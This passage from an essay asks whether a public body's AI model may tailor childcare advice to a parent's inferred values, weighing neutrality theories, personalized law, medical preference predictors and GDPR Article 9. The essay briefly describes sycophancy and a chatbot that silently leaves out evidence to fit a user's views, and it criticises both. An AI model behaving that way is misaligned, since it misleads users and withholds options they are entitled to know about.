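The main weakness of the same-answer test is that it can't detect a slant that everyone receives, as the page for parents returning to work shows. In discussing uniform neutrality, Fisher and colleagues likewise point out that a system can give every user the same biased answer.

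Tailoring passes the equal-service test only if the assistant has understood each parent correctly. If Ruth is in fact planning to return to work, she loses a few seconds when the assistant lists her options in an unhelpful order, but she could miss out on a nursery place if it leaves the nursery off the list.

The last row passes every test because it mentions values without depending on the reader's values. The same-answer test also allows Ruth to ask which scheme offers a religious setting and get an answer about religious settings, as long as Helen would get the same answer to the same question. A chatbot can therefore give people much of what they want from tailoring without tailoring its answers to them.

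Fisher and colleagues contrast uniform neutrality with "reflective neutrality", in which a system mirrors the user's bias. They take the name from therapists who repeat a patient's thought back to her. They credit it with usefulness, clarity and respect for users' control, but not with safety or fairness. Reflective neutrality differs from the equal-service test because a system can agree with a user without helping her pursue her aims. If Ruth wrongly believes that a nursery place would cost more than she earns, a system that mirrors her will confirm the mistake and fail to help her. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe.

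### Which version of neutrality supports which test

Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification restrict a public body's reasons, so neither requires any of the three tests. An operator that puts the home-care payment first for Ruth just to save her time isn't trying to keep mothers at home and hasn't judged that they belong there. An operator can also breach both kinds of neutrality while giving everyone the same page, if it chose the page's content for a forbidden reason. On either view, a difference between two answers is at most evidence of what the operator intended.

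Neutrality of treatment applies more directly to the answers, because it concerns the help the state gives. Giving everyone the same answer resembles what Patten calls privatization, where the state applies general rules and singles nobody out. Giving a complete list of schemes resembles generic entanglement, because almost any parent can use it. Giving people different answers that help them equally resembles evenhandedness, as with the skateboard park and the swimming pool. Patten considers privatization the purest of these strategies but accepts that a liberal state will sometimes have good reason to choose another, and he doesn't say how it should decide.

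His theory therefore permits all three tests. It seems to fit the same-options test best, because applying it requires measuring what the state gives, and facts and options are the parts of an answer that anyone can count. An auditor can check whether the assistant told Ruth about the nursery much more easily than whether it encouraged both parents equally.

If "service" means how well a person's life goes afterwards, the equal-service test rests on neutrality of effect. A parent who wants a forest school that the state doesn't fund could then complain about the assistant, much as the cricket players could complain about the field. It is better to judge only the advice. An assistant that promptly tells her that no scheme covers forest schools has served her as well as advice can. The test is then a form of neutrality of treatment, so the usual objections to neutrality of effect don't apply.

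Philosophers have had a similar argument about how states should treat minorities. *Le principe de neutralité comme justification des exemptions religieuses* (Leyva, 2021) describes two camps. One favours "benign neglect", under which the state recognises no cultural or religious group. The other thinks public institutions already favour the majority and must therefore accommodate everyone else. *Pierik and van der Burg on Neutrality* (2011) describes general laws as a classic tool of neutrality because they affect all citizens equally, "or so it is assumed". The case for tailoring chatbot answers also draws on doubt about that assumption.

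### The case for tailoring

Set out in steps, the case is this:

1. A state that wants its citizens to be able to pursue their own good should give them advice they can use.
2. Usable advice leaves things out and puts other things first, because people don't read long answers.
3. Any one selection or order suits some conceptions of the good better than others.
4. Good human officials handle this by adapting to the person in front of them.
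5. So a government assistant should adapt as well.

Few people would dispute the first step. On the second, the law professors Porat and Strahilevitz describe what happens when advisers leave nothing out in *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014). Warnings pile up until consumers stop reading them. Single men who live alone read about the risks of taking a medicine during pregnancy, childless pensioners are told that toddlers can swallow small parts, and devout Mormons are told not to mix the medicine with alcohol. Porat and Strahilevitz conclude that too much disclosure can be as bad as too little.

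This is right, but most of the examples depend on facts about people's circumstances. Only the Mormon example relies on values, and it is the least convincing. A Mormon who has secretly started drinking needs the warning more than most patients do, and is unlikely to ask for it. The second step therefore supports omitting information based on f much more than it supports omitting information based on v.

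The third step draws on Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor. In *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, he argues that nobody can avoid choice architecture, the setting in which people meet their options, and that governments inevitably influence choices through it. For example, one scheme has to come first on the list of childcare schemes. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) adds evidence that the same message can affect people very differently. Calorie labels seem to change behaviour more among people with good self-control than among the people they are meant for. Home energy reports save people money on average, yet some people would pay not to receive them. He concludes that targeted action would do better than treating everyone the same.

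The assistant must list the schemes in some order, but that order need not reflect a view about family life. It could be alphabetical, by closing date or random. Any of these orders would happen to help somebody, but the public body wouldn't have chosen it for that reason. The body could also show a draft to parents with different outlooks and rewrite what confuses them.

Some slant would probably remain even then. A mother who doesn't think of raising her own daughter as childcare may overlook a page headed "childcare", and a different heading would lead someone else to overlook it. So the third step is true, but it is a reason to try writing the common answer more carefully before writing several answers.

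The fourth step appeals to what good officials already do. Zacka (2017), in *When the State Meets the Street*, studies street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal with the public in person. Rules can't settle every case, so these officials have to use discretion. Zacka thinks they should stay sensitive to efficiency, fairness, responsiveness and respect, all at once. The daily pressure of the work makes this difficult, and many cope by focusing on one part of the role at the expense of the others. He describes three types who go wrong in this way: the indifferent official, the enforcer and the caregiver.

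An assistant that ignored everything Ruth wrote would be somewhat like the indifferent official, but one that only responded to her would resemble the caregiver. Responsiveness is only one of Zacka's four demands, and fairness to Helen is another. An assistant can also respond to Ruth's situation without involving her religion, as a clerk would by noticing that she is exhausted and explaining the form slowly.

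Human discretion also comes with safeguards that an assistant may lack. According to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2018), Zacka found that case managers reason by comparing new cases with familiar ones, and that colleagues can hold each other to account, especially in an office that welcomes people with different moral dispositions. A blind spot in an assistant built on a single model affects every conversation in the country, while a caseworker's blind spot affects one caseload and a colleague may notice it.

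The case for tailoring therefore shows that a uniform answer isn't automatically fair, and that a public body should care whether Ruth can use what it tells her. But it doesn't show that the body must tailor the answer to her values, because a better answer for everyone will often be enough.

### From nudges to personalized law

The most developed proposals for fitting official decisions to individuals come from lawyers and behavioural economists. Many start from the nudge, which influences a choice without removing any option. *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) gives warnings, reminders, labels and automatic enrolment as examples. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed in *Nudge* (2008) that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

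This is close to the equal-service test, and it is clearly better than letting officials decide what is good for people. It works well when people already know what they want, such as a valid passport before a holiday, but it is less helpful when the choice itself may change their values. Ruth may be glad of her choice after a year whether she stays at home or uses the nursery. If so, her later judgement would justify a nudge in either direction.

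People may also think an untailored answer serves them better. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes research in which Democrats preferred left-wing answers to charged political questions over right-wing ones, and Republicans the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers most. The result may not carry over to childcare schemes, which are a less charged subject, but it is a reason not to assume that people want official answers to reflect their outlook.

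Sunstein has more recently proposed choice engines, which recommend options based on what people tell them about themselves and their preferences. Someone shopping for a laptop might ask for one that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours. Sunstein tried using ChatGPT as a choice engine, telling it that he had a house in a suburb and liked large dogs. The breeds it suggested almost perfectly matched his tastes.

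In both examples the chooser says what he wants. A government version could ask every parent whether a religious setting, time at home or an early return to work matters to her, and rank the schemes accordingly. It would then use values she had declared, and it would pass the same-options test if it also displayed the full list. This seems to be the best form of tailoring available.

Sunstein describes worse forms, in which moderately paternalistic engines put extra clicks, or an "are you sure you want to?", in front of options the designer thinks unwise. A public body that put that question in front of the faith-run nursery alone would not be neutral. He also warns that self-interested or badly informed designers could misuse choice engines. This is a concern with childcare because the state pays for all three schemes, and they probably don't cost the same. A parent may be wary of a shop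 that recommends its most expensive laptop, but she is less likely to suspect that a ministry has ranked childcare schemes by what they cost the ministry.

Porat and Strahilevitz would have the law predict what people want. In research they cite on wills, 55% of married fathers left everything to their spouse, compared with 34% of married mothers, so they suggest that the rules for people who die without a will could differ by sex. A more ambitious version would give a sample of people plenty of time and information to choose, then assign everyone else the choices of those in the sample who most resemble them.

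They apply the same thinking to official information. A government could send air-quality warnings only to people with asthma and their parents, or advise new parents to put babies to sleep on their backs, wording the advice to suit each parent's personality. They think the content may vary too, as long as everything the government says is truthful. That condition is too weak for a public body, because an answer can be entirely truthful and still leave out the subsidised nursery.

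*Personalized Law* (Ben-Shahar and Porat, 2021) extends the approach from defaults to commands. It describes a system in which skilled doctors would face higher standards of care, the most vulnerable consumers would get stronger protection, and speed limits could vary with the driver's experience. In the University of Chicago Law School's *What If We Each Had Our Own Laws?* (2022), Ben-Shahar calls equality under uniform law "a myth" because educated and affluent people get more out of protections given to everyone. He cites Anatole France's joke about laws that forbid rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges.

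He has a point, and it probably applies to official websites as well. But almost everything in these examples varies with facts. Finland already sets traffic fines by one such fact, the driver's disposable income. A person can fully support that rule and see no reason for the state to treat a Catholic driver differently from an atheist with the same income.

Under personalized rules, people will also adjust their conduct to get the rule they prefer, as *To Thine Own Self Be True?* (Kominers, 2020) points out. If some parents learned that the assistant lists more nursery places for people who mention a career, they would mention one whatever they believed. The assistant would then be responding to tactics, and parents who didn't know to do this would lose out. This problem hardly arises under the same-options test, because nobody can get a longer list by pretending.

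### Room to change one's mind

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls says citizens have two moral powers, a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. An assistant that shows Ruth only what fits her current values may help her pursue them, but it makes them harder to revise, because she can't reconsider her views about nurseries in light of an offer she doesn't know about.

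Free Systems gives an example. Someone asks a chatbot whether the law should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors. The chatbot scans her history, finds that she cares about trans inclusion and gives her the best case against restrictions. It leaves out the evidence that some treatments may be harmful and the stricter guidelines that several European countries have adopted, and she doesn't know that anything is missing. If she had read about them, she might well have kept her opinion, but she would have understood the people who disagree with her.

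Porat and Strahilevitz answer the worry that people change by arguing that adults' values and personalities are fairly stable, and that anyone who does change can opt out of personalization. As evidence of stability, they cite a study that followed people from age 33 to 42 and found average correlations of .85 for men and .78 for women in the main personality traits.

The first reply is weak. The same paper reports much lower correlations over several decades, between .20 and .38 for some traits. Personality also differs from values, since a cheerful and orderly person can lose her faith without becoming less cheerful or orderly. And a parent who asks about childcare for a one-year-old is at a point in life when people often rethink what matters to them.

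Opting out is a better reply, but it depends on people knowing what they can opt out of. A person can find out how the law will divide her estate and write a will to prevent it, but Ruth isn't warned that the assistant has left out a scheme. If the answer ended by clearly saying that other schemes exist and offering to show them, the objection would be much weaker, though the assistant would then come close to passing the same-options test.

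Matching people to their present preferences raises a further difficulty, because their surroundings may have shaped those preferences. The legal scholar Elizabeth Emens worries that some women take their husband's surname because a sexist convention has shaped what they want. Porat and Strahilevitz share this concern and reject a default that would change the surnames of wives but not of husbands. They think a finer-grained default might be acceptable if it also took account of things like education and shopping habits, but this doesn't answer the worry. If Ruth prefers to stay at home partly because nobody she knows has ever used a nursery, predicting her preference more accurately will only reproduce the effect of her surroundings more closely.

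The revision objection is strong against leaving out options, weaker against reordering them, and very weak against changing the tone. It applies equally to a uniform answer that omits the faith-run nursery for everybody. So it supports the same-options test, with the added requirement that the common list be complete, but gives no particular support to the same-answer test.

A broader version of the objection is that relying on choice engines can weaken people's ability to choose at all. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, defends these engines as compatible with autonomy and dignity because they leave people free to choose otherwise. Brendan McCord replies in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* that this freedom isn't enough. Following John Stuart Mill, who thought that people develop judgement by exercising it, McCord argues that someone who lets an engine weigh every important decision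 keeps all her options but gradually loses the ability to assess them. He cites an experiment in which school students who used ChatGPT did 48% better on practice work but 17% worse on an exam without it.

This may be a serious problem for assistants that people consult all day, but it is a smaller one for a benefits service that most people contact a few times a year. Because it applies to uniform recommendations as well as tailored ones, it is a reason to explain the options and let people weigh them, rather than a reason to give everyone the same recommendation.

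### Holding the state to its word

Anyone can read a leaflet that a ministry prints. A church can complain that it leaves out faith-run nurseries, and a journalist can compare it with the law. If a chatbot gives every citizen a different answer in private, there is no common text to check. A government could tell religious parents that it supports mothers who stay at home, and tell career-minded parents that it is helping mothers back to work. Both statements might be true, but the government might never have to explain how they fit together.

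Assistants give a government a power over its messages that it never had with clerks, because one change to an assistant's instructions can alter what a whole section of the population hears at once. Clerks have always given advice in private too, and nobody concluded that they must all say the same thing, but the differences in their advice were mostly local and accidental.

However, central control also makes tailoring easier to check. A researcher can ask an assistant the same question a thousand times, posing as a different user each time, which would be impractical with clerks. Publicity is therefore a strong objection to tailoring that outsiders can't examine, but a much weaker one when they can.

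It doesn't fully justify the same-answer test, either. Even a uniform assistant writes each reply anew, so its replies aren't a public document like a leaflet. Citizens need a published record of the facts and options that apply to each set of circumstances, so that anyone can check an answer against it. An assistant that passes the same-options test meets this need if the government publishes that record. The record wouldn't cover tone, so a government could still praise home life to one audience and careers to another, then defend itself by pointing to a correct list. That is a good reason to keep praise out of the answers altogether.

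### Should advice follow general rules?

A final objection comes from the rule of law. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight ways in which a ruler can fail to make law, and the first is to have no general rules and decide every case as it comes up. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that people who obey general rules, made without regard to whom they will affect, are not subject to anyone else's will. A state that deals with each citizen on different terms seems to give up this protection.

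In *Law is Impersonal*, Endicott applies the objection to personalized law, but not to general rules that treat people differently. He favours parking fines that rise with income. If drivers in a higher income band pay two and a half times the basic fine, everyone is still under one general rule, and probably a fairer one. He also thinks the British income tax, which treats people differently in many ways, is far superior to a poll tax that charges everyone the same. He objects to a system in which an algorithm analyses a person's spending to determine what she can afford to pay. The demand would be based on no rule, only on "the unregulated say-so of the machine", and he considers this arbitrary even if the machine is honest and well designed.

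Ben-Shahar and Porat compare personalized law to personalized medicine, and ask why law shouldn't enjoy the same benefits. Endicott answers that law "does not treat, teach, or nurture". A doctor's purpose is to help the patient, so uniform treatment has no value in itself, while law exists to order a community and often needs uniformity to do it. The comparison favours some tailoring by a government assistant, because giving advice is a kind of teaching. Explaining the home-care payment to Ruth with an example from family life doesn't change the law, so a demand for general rules is no reason to forbid it.

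The objection has more force when an answer affects what people receive. If religious parents hear about one set of childcare schemes and secular parents about another, the two groups will in practice live under different systems of support, even if all three schemes have general rules. Endicott and Yeung argue in *The death of law?* that the state may pursue the benefits of personalization only in ways consistent with the agency that law should give individuals. A citizen can hardly exercise that agency over an entitlement she hasn't been told about.

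Defenders of tailoring can also reply that the same tailoring rule can apply to everyone. A public body can publish a rule such as "Show the faith-run nursery first to any parent who says she wants a religious setting." Ruth can then see why her list is in that order, and Helen could get the same list by saying the same thing. This defence is much harder to make for a model that moves the home-care payment up Ruth's list because she wrote that God had blessed her family. No official decided that those words should have that effect, and the public body may be unable to tell her what rule, if any, the model followed.

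## May a public body guess a citizen's values instead of asking?

An assistant that reorders Ruth's list because of her remark about God has guessed what she wants instead of asking her. If the guess is right, she gets the same answer as if she had stated her wishes, so how the assistant arrived at it may not seem to matter.

Doctors face a similar question about patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Some of these patients have written an advance directive, which sets out the treatments they would accept. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock held that a directive is "performative", meaning that the patient makes a decision by writing it, much as people make a promise by saying "I promise". In their view, it is therefore more than good evidence of what the patient would choose. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, quote Buchanan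 and Brock's conclusion that indirect evidence of a preference "does not have the same moral weight as evidence of deliberate choice".

Declared values work the same way on a smaller scale. A parent who says she wants a religious setting gives the assistant both a fact about herself and permission to use it, while Ruth's remark supplies at most the fact. Funer and Hempeler also give a simpler reason to prefer what people say, which is that a wish someone has thought about and expressed is direct evidence of what they want, while a prediction is indirect evidence even when it is usually right. This advantage would shrink if models became very good at guessing, but the assistant would still lack the person's permission to use its guess.

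### Judging a person by her group

One objection to guessing a citizen's values is that it treats her as a typical member of her group. The US Supreme Court has often said that the government must treat citizens as individuals and not as "simply components of a racial, religious, sexual or national class". In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), it barred prosecutors from removing jurors on the assumption that they would favour a defendant of their own race. In *Miller v. Johnson* (1995), it objected to voting districts drawn mainly by race, because such districts are based on the assumption that voters of one race think alike. If the state may not guess a person's politics from her race, then arguably it may not guess from Ruth's religion how she wants to bring up her daughter.

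The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), accepts that the state should treat people as individuals but thinks the Court has misunderstood what this involves. His argument has three steps:

1. People are individuals in a morally important sense because they are autonomous. They can reflect and choose, and their past choices have partly made them who they are.
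2. Respecting someone as an individual therefore means giving reasonable weight to evidence of her own choices, where it is relevant and reasonably available. It also means predicting her behaviour in a way that leaves room for her to choose differently.
3. Neither demand requires anyone to ignore statistics or group membership.

For Eidelson, an inference from a group is disrespectful when it takes the place of better evidence about the person. He compares forming a view of someone while disregarding her choices to judging a work of art while disregarding everything the artist did to the raw materials. An employer disregards an applicant's choices by rejecting him for an old conviction despite obvious evidence that he has turned his life around. But predicting that minority-owned broadcasters will air more neglected viewpoints doesn't disrespect any broadcaster.

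On this account, the assistant's guess about Ruth is not wrong simply because it uses her religion. She chose her words, so responding to them is partly responding to her. But the assistant first infers a religious outlook from her wording, and then infers from that outlook that she wants to stay at home. The second inference relies entirely on what religious parents tend to want. The assistant could find out whether Ruth plans to return to work by asking her one question.

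The employer in Eidelson's example already has the better evidence and disregards it, whereas the assistant would have to ask for it. But an answer that takes a few seconds to get seems to count as reasonably available. If so, the objection applies to guessing when asking is easy, but mostly not when asking is impossible.

Even very strong statistics may not remove the discomfort of guessing a citizen's values. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, uses a well-known legal example. A blue bus hits Jane's car. One company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city, but a somewhat reliable witness says that the bus belonged to the other company. A civil court needs only to find a claim more likely true than not, so Jane should apparently win against the larger company. The overwhelming majority of American courts would still rule against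 her because they want some evidence about this particular bus. Most legal scholars agree, even if the figure rises to 99.9%.

Sharadin argues that anyone who agrees with the courts should also worry about acting on statistical predictions of what people want, though he doesn't settle whether the courts are right. The comparison is rather weak when the assistant only orders a list of childcare options, because a court imposes a liability, while a parent can still choose freely from the list. It is stronger if the assistant omits the nursery, because that takes the option away from Ruth based on evidence about other people.

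### Authority over one's own values

Sharadin also describes a case in which an accident leaves you unconscious. Your advance directive refuses extensive palliative care in exactly these circumstances, but the hospital's doctors provide it anyway, because 99.94% of people with your demographic characteristics prefer to have it. Nobody would defend the hospital, yet your grounds for complaint are surprisingly hard to identify. People can be wrong about their own preferences, so the statistics may be more reliable than your directive. And if you wrote the directive only to get the care you want, you have no separate interest in having the doctors obey it.

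Even so, many people will feel that the hospital has wronged you, and Sharadin sometimes feels this too. Buchanan and Brock's view explains this feeling by pointing out that the doctors replaced your decision with a finding about you. Even an accurate finding can't excuse that, because the decision was yours to make.

The guess about Ruth's values is much less serious, because it doesn't override any decision she has made. She can still read the list and choose from it. The objection would apply fully if she had said she wanted a nursery place and the assistant kept listing the home-care payment first because of how she writes. If an assistant guesses at all, it should therefore drop a guess as soon as the person states a contrary wish.

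Guessing also takes away the option to decline to answer. Many people would rather not tell a ministry what they believe, including some who often mention God. If an official asks, they can say that it is none of the government's business, but they get no such chance when software guesses their beliefs.

Defenders of inference can reply that autonomy includes getting what fits one's values, as well as making the decision. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, which reports a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, meaning that patients should be able to understand their options and decide, from autonomy as authenticity, meaning that the decision should match their values. A good prediction can help with authenticity, even when a patient is unconscious and can't decide. But Ruth can answer questions, so asking her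 can serve both kinds of autonomy.

### Mistakes that nobody can see

People can usually tell when a clerk has misjudged them. If a clerk assumes that Ruth will stay at home with her child, she can say that she is going back to work in March. But an assistant's answer looks like the official list of options, so she has no reason to suspect that another parent's list begins differently, and she doesn't know there is an assumption to correct. The mistake can also grow during the conversation, because the model's earlier answers influence its later ones.

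The assistant could make its guess visible by asking Ruth, "You mentioned your faith. Would you like to see religious settings first?" This is far better than a silent guess because she can say no, but some people will find it unsettling for a government to announce what it has noticed about their religion. The assistant would also ask only people who sound religious, though believers who hadn't mentioned their faith might welcome the question too. It could avoid both problems by asking every parent what matters to her, as a choice engine would, and making the question easy to skip.

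### Is it too much trouble to ask?

Defenders of inference point out that questions take time, and people who deal with public offices already answer too many. Vought makes the same complaint about federal agencies in his memorandum on Login.gov, but he proposes letting people set their own preferences and, if they consent, reusing information they have already provided. He tells agencies to consider the privacy risks of reuse, particularly where people gave the information for another purpose. He wants agencies to ask once and keep the answer, which is different from inferring it from how someone writes.

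Asking citizens about their values places little burden on them, because most questions to a government assistant, such as how to replace a lost card, don't involve anyone's idea of a good life. Where values do matter, the assistant can avoid guessing by adding one optional question, or by giving everyone the complete list of options and asking nothing.

A better defence is that people reveal their values by choosing. Suppose the records show that Ruth took the home-care payment for an older child. That choice had real consequences for her, and Eidelson's account requires others to take such choices seriously. It is also better evidence of her values than a turn of phrase. But the records don't show why she made the choice or whether she regretted it. The nursery may have been full, or she may have hated the year at home. It is sensible to mention the choice ("Last time you took the home-care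 payment") and let her say whether she would make it again.

Finally, the fact that officials also guess citizens' values doesn't justify an assistant guessing when it could ask. Clerks can't help noticing accents, clothes and crucifixes, but they can still ask a parent what she wants. We would think less of a clerk who saw a crucifix and quietly put away the nursery leaflet instead of asking. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, warn against holding a machine to a higher standard than the humans who do the same job. Their warning is fair when someone has to guess, but expecting the assistant to ask holds it to the same standard as the clerk.

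### What doctors must find out

English and Scottish law has already dealt with professionals who assumed they knew what people would want to hear. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a diabetic woman who gave birth in 1999. Diabetic mothers tend to have large babies, and there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck. She had told her obstetrician more than once that she was anxious about a vaginal delivery. The obstetrician followed her usual policy of not mentioning the risk, because she thought most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen caused a catastrophic injury.

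Under the older approach, doctors generally had to tell a patient only as much as a responsible body of doctors would have. The court replaced this with a duty to take reasonable care that the patient knows of any material risks and any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

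The Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker* shows why the law needs to consider what matters to the particular patient. A woman who was blind in one eye anxiously asked about the risks of an operation. One risk was blindness in her other eye, which mattered far more to her than it would to most people.

The judgment clearly supports fitting information to a person, including to her values. Lady Hale, one of the judges, thought the obstetrician's preference for vaginal delivery looked more like a moral judgement than a medical one. She wrote that a patient may value natural birth greatly and accept its risks, or give it up to avoid them. The judgment also allows some inference, because a doctor who should have noticed what a patient cared about can't plead that she never said so.

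But under this test, a doctor's inferences about a patient can only add to what she is told. He must tell every patient what a reasonable person in her position would want to know, and what he knows about her may require him to tell her more. For example, a surgeon might mention a slight risk of hoarseness to a professional singer. He may not leave out a serious risk because a patient seems unlikely to mind. He may withhold it if hearing it would seriously harm her health, or if she has made it clear that she doesn't want to discuss risks, in which case he is following a preference she has declared.

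The court also said that a doctor should learn what matters to a patient through dialogue. A doctor doesn't fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely collecting signatures on consent forms. The judges rejected the objection that consultations are too short for this. They said the law had to impose the duty so that even doctors who are hurried or have little skill at conversation would pause and have the discussion.

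*Montgomery* is about negligence and a patient's control over her own body, so it does not govern advice about childcare. Its reasoning carries over quite well, though, because a parent also chooses between alternatives that she may rank by her own values. It supports giving every parent the same complete list and talking with her about what matters to her. A public body has less use for the power to add information for one person. A surgeon has to select which risks to mention because he can't tell every patient about all of them, but a website can tell every parent which nurseries hold daily prayers, on a linked page if necessary, without guessing who would like to know.

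### Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

In medicine, Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, propose guessing what a patient would choose with a "patient preference predictor". Researchers would survey a representative sample of adults about themselves and the treatment they would want in various conditions. A statistical model would then estimate a given patient's choice from the answers of people like her. Their example is an unconscious woman of 57 with a college education, a head injury and less than a 1% chance of ever reasoning or communicating again. The planned survey has 110 to 130 questions, including some about religion and political views and how important each is to the person.

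A ministry that built such a tool for childcare advice would cause an outcry. The medical proposal is reasonable because doctors would consult the predictor only when it is unclear both what the patient would want and which treatment would be best for her. Someone, usually a relative, then has to guess, and Funer and Hempeler cite a review in which relatives were wrong about a third of the time. The prediction could aid discussion or serve as a default that relatives could overrule.

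Critics objected that the predictor relies on facts about other people. In reply, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version, a language model further trained on the patient's own emails, social media posts and health records. Doctors could use this "digital psychological twin", as they call it, to predict which treatment the patient would prefer. They want its use to be voluntary whenever possible. People would decide in advance whether to have a twin, which sources it could draw on and how much weight it should get against their relatives' views. For patients who have left no instructions, Earp and colleagues list several options, from asking a relative for consent to going ahead without any consent, but don't choose between them.

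Two years later, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, could point to an early prototype that was right up to 70.6% of the time, about as good as relatives or slightly better. Two of its developers, Starke and Jox, had been among the critics of the idea. The paper also answers the published objections:

- **Reasons:** Starke and Jox argued that a model can't understand the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences. The 2024 paper had already replied to a similar objection that we don't demand this of relatives. If a husband correctly reports what his wife said she wanted, nobody asks whether he fully grasps why.
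- **Validation:** Nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of an unconscious patient. The authors accept this but note that it applies equally to relatives. Researchers can at least test both on people who are still able to answer.
- **Prompting:** Small changes in the wording of a question, such as its politeness, can change a model's prediction. The authors agree that this needs systematic testing.

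Other objections are harder to answer. The philosopher Mainz argues that people have preferences about how others work out what they want. Someone might accept her sister's guess but hate a computer combing through her old posts. Earp and colleagues reply that she can opt out, but that helps only if somebody asks her in time. Other writers doubt that people are the same online as they are in real life. Earp and colleagues also worry that language models sound equally confident whether or not their answers are well founded, so tired doctors and relatives may trust them too much.

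The defenders have a strong case when patients have left no instructions, because the only alternatives are other guesses or a judgement about what is medically best. But that case does not justify guessing the values of someone who can speak. In medical ethics, a patient's expressed wishes take priority over the wishes others presume her to have, and even the predictor's supporters accept this. An assistant that infers Ruth's values while she is sitting at the keyboard is guessing when it could ask her.

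One suggestion from this debate would work well in a public office. Ballantyne and Style propose that the predictor draft an advance directive while the person is still well, so that she can correct and approve it. Funer and Hempeler likewise want developers to work harder on tools that help people express their wishes. A government assistant could help an undecided parent work out what matters to her, show her a short summary and use it once she agrees. People tend to accept the drafts they are given, so the assistant should build the summary from her answers to open questions, without adding guesses.

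### European law on inferred beliefs

Article 9(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, prohibits processing personal data that reveal someone's political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, ethnic origin or trade union membership. The same prohibition covers data about health and sex life. Article 9(2) lists exceptions.

The word "reveal" leaves it unclear whether the ban covers conclusions that someone could draw from ordinary data. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered this question in August 2022 in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of bodies that received public money to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations named each person's spouse or partner. A partner's name is not sensitive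 in itself, but readers can often deduce from it whether the person declaring is gay.

The court ruled that publishing such data counts as processing sensitive data. As Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains, the prohibition covers any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information", unless an exception applies. According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, deleting the religion column from a database may not be enough, because an organisation that uses machine learning must also check whether its software uses proxies for religion. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the organisation was not trying to obtain it.

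Article 9 therefore applies when an assistant treats Ruth as religious because of her wording, even if she is an atheist with a devout grandmother. Helen has less protection, because wanting a career is not a religious or political belief and can hardly be called a philosophical one. The GDPR's general rules apply to a guess about her ambitions, but Article 9 probably doesn't. The law thus protects some conceptions of the good much more strongly than others, which is somewhat at odds with the aim of state neutrality between them.

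A public body that wants to use inferred beliefs has to find an exception that fits. Four are worth considering:

| Exception in Article 9(2) | Would it cover a guess about a parent's beliefs? |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Only if she agrees to the guessing. It fits declared values much better. |
| Data she has manifestly made public | No, because a message to a chatbot is private. |
| Obligations and rights under social security and social protection law | Only if a law authorises the use and it is necessary. |
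| Substantial public interest | Only if a law provides for it, and the use is necessary and proportionate. |

According to the GDPR's preamble, consent given to a public authority may not be free, because the authority has so much more power than the person. That danger is smaller if a parent who refuses gets the same complete list as everyone else. The two exceptions that depend on legislation both require necessity, and a body that could have asked will struggle to show that it needed to guess. The court also applied a strict standard in the Lithuanian case, holding that publishing partners' names online went further than the fight against corruption required.

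The GDPR also has separate rules on decisions made entirely by machines, but Article 9 applies whether or not the assistant decides anything.

### A guess that lasts one conversation

The GDPR applies even if an operator keeps no profiles and its assistant only makes a guess, uses it to order a list and deletes everything when the chat ends. The regulation defines "processing" as any operation on personal data and lists both use and erasure as examples. Deletion does reduce the harm, since nobody can leak or misuse a deleted guess.

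Whether anyone can identify the person matters more. Ruth's messages are plainly personal data if she has signed in, and they may be even if she hasn't, since internet addresses and the details people type can sometimes identify them. A system like Poland's, which strips out identifying details, may fall outside the GDPR once it has removed them all, however much it guesses. Data protection law would then not apply to an anonymous parent whose list leaves out the nursery.

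What counts as a guess is also debatable. Software might ask the model to label each user "religious" or "secular" and choose a template accordingly. Article 9 clearly covers that label. But a model can also adjust its answer to Ruth's wording without recording any conclusion about her, and nobody could point to when it inferred her religion.

Under the court's broad reading, this may not matter, because Ruth's message already reveals a belief. But then any assistant that reads the message is processing sensitive data, even if it ignores the remark about God, and it would be absurd to forbid a public body to answer her. The best solution is to distinguish between purposes. The body needs a legal ground to handle stray remarks when answering questions, but that ground shouldn't extend to using them to tailor the answers. This fits the GDPR's general rule that organisations should use data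 only for the purposes they collected it for, though a court might disagree.

Britain kept its own version of Article 9 when it left the EU, and the 2022 ruling does not bind its courts. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has taken a narrower view in its guidance, under which Article 9 covers an inference depending on how certain it is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately. An assistant that labels users by religion would be covered, while one whose tone drifts with the user's wording may not be. This creates a poor incentive, because an operator could do better by not finding out what its model does.

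### Plans to change the GDPR

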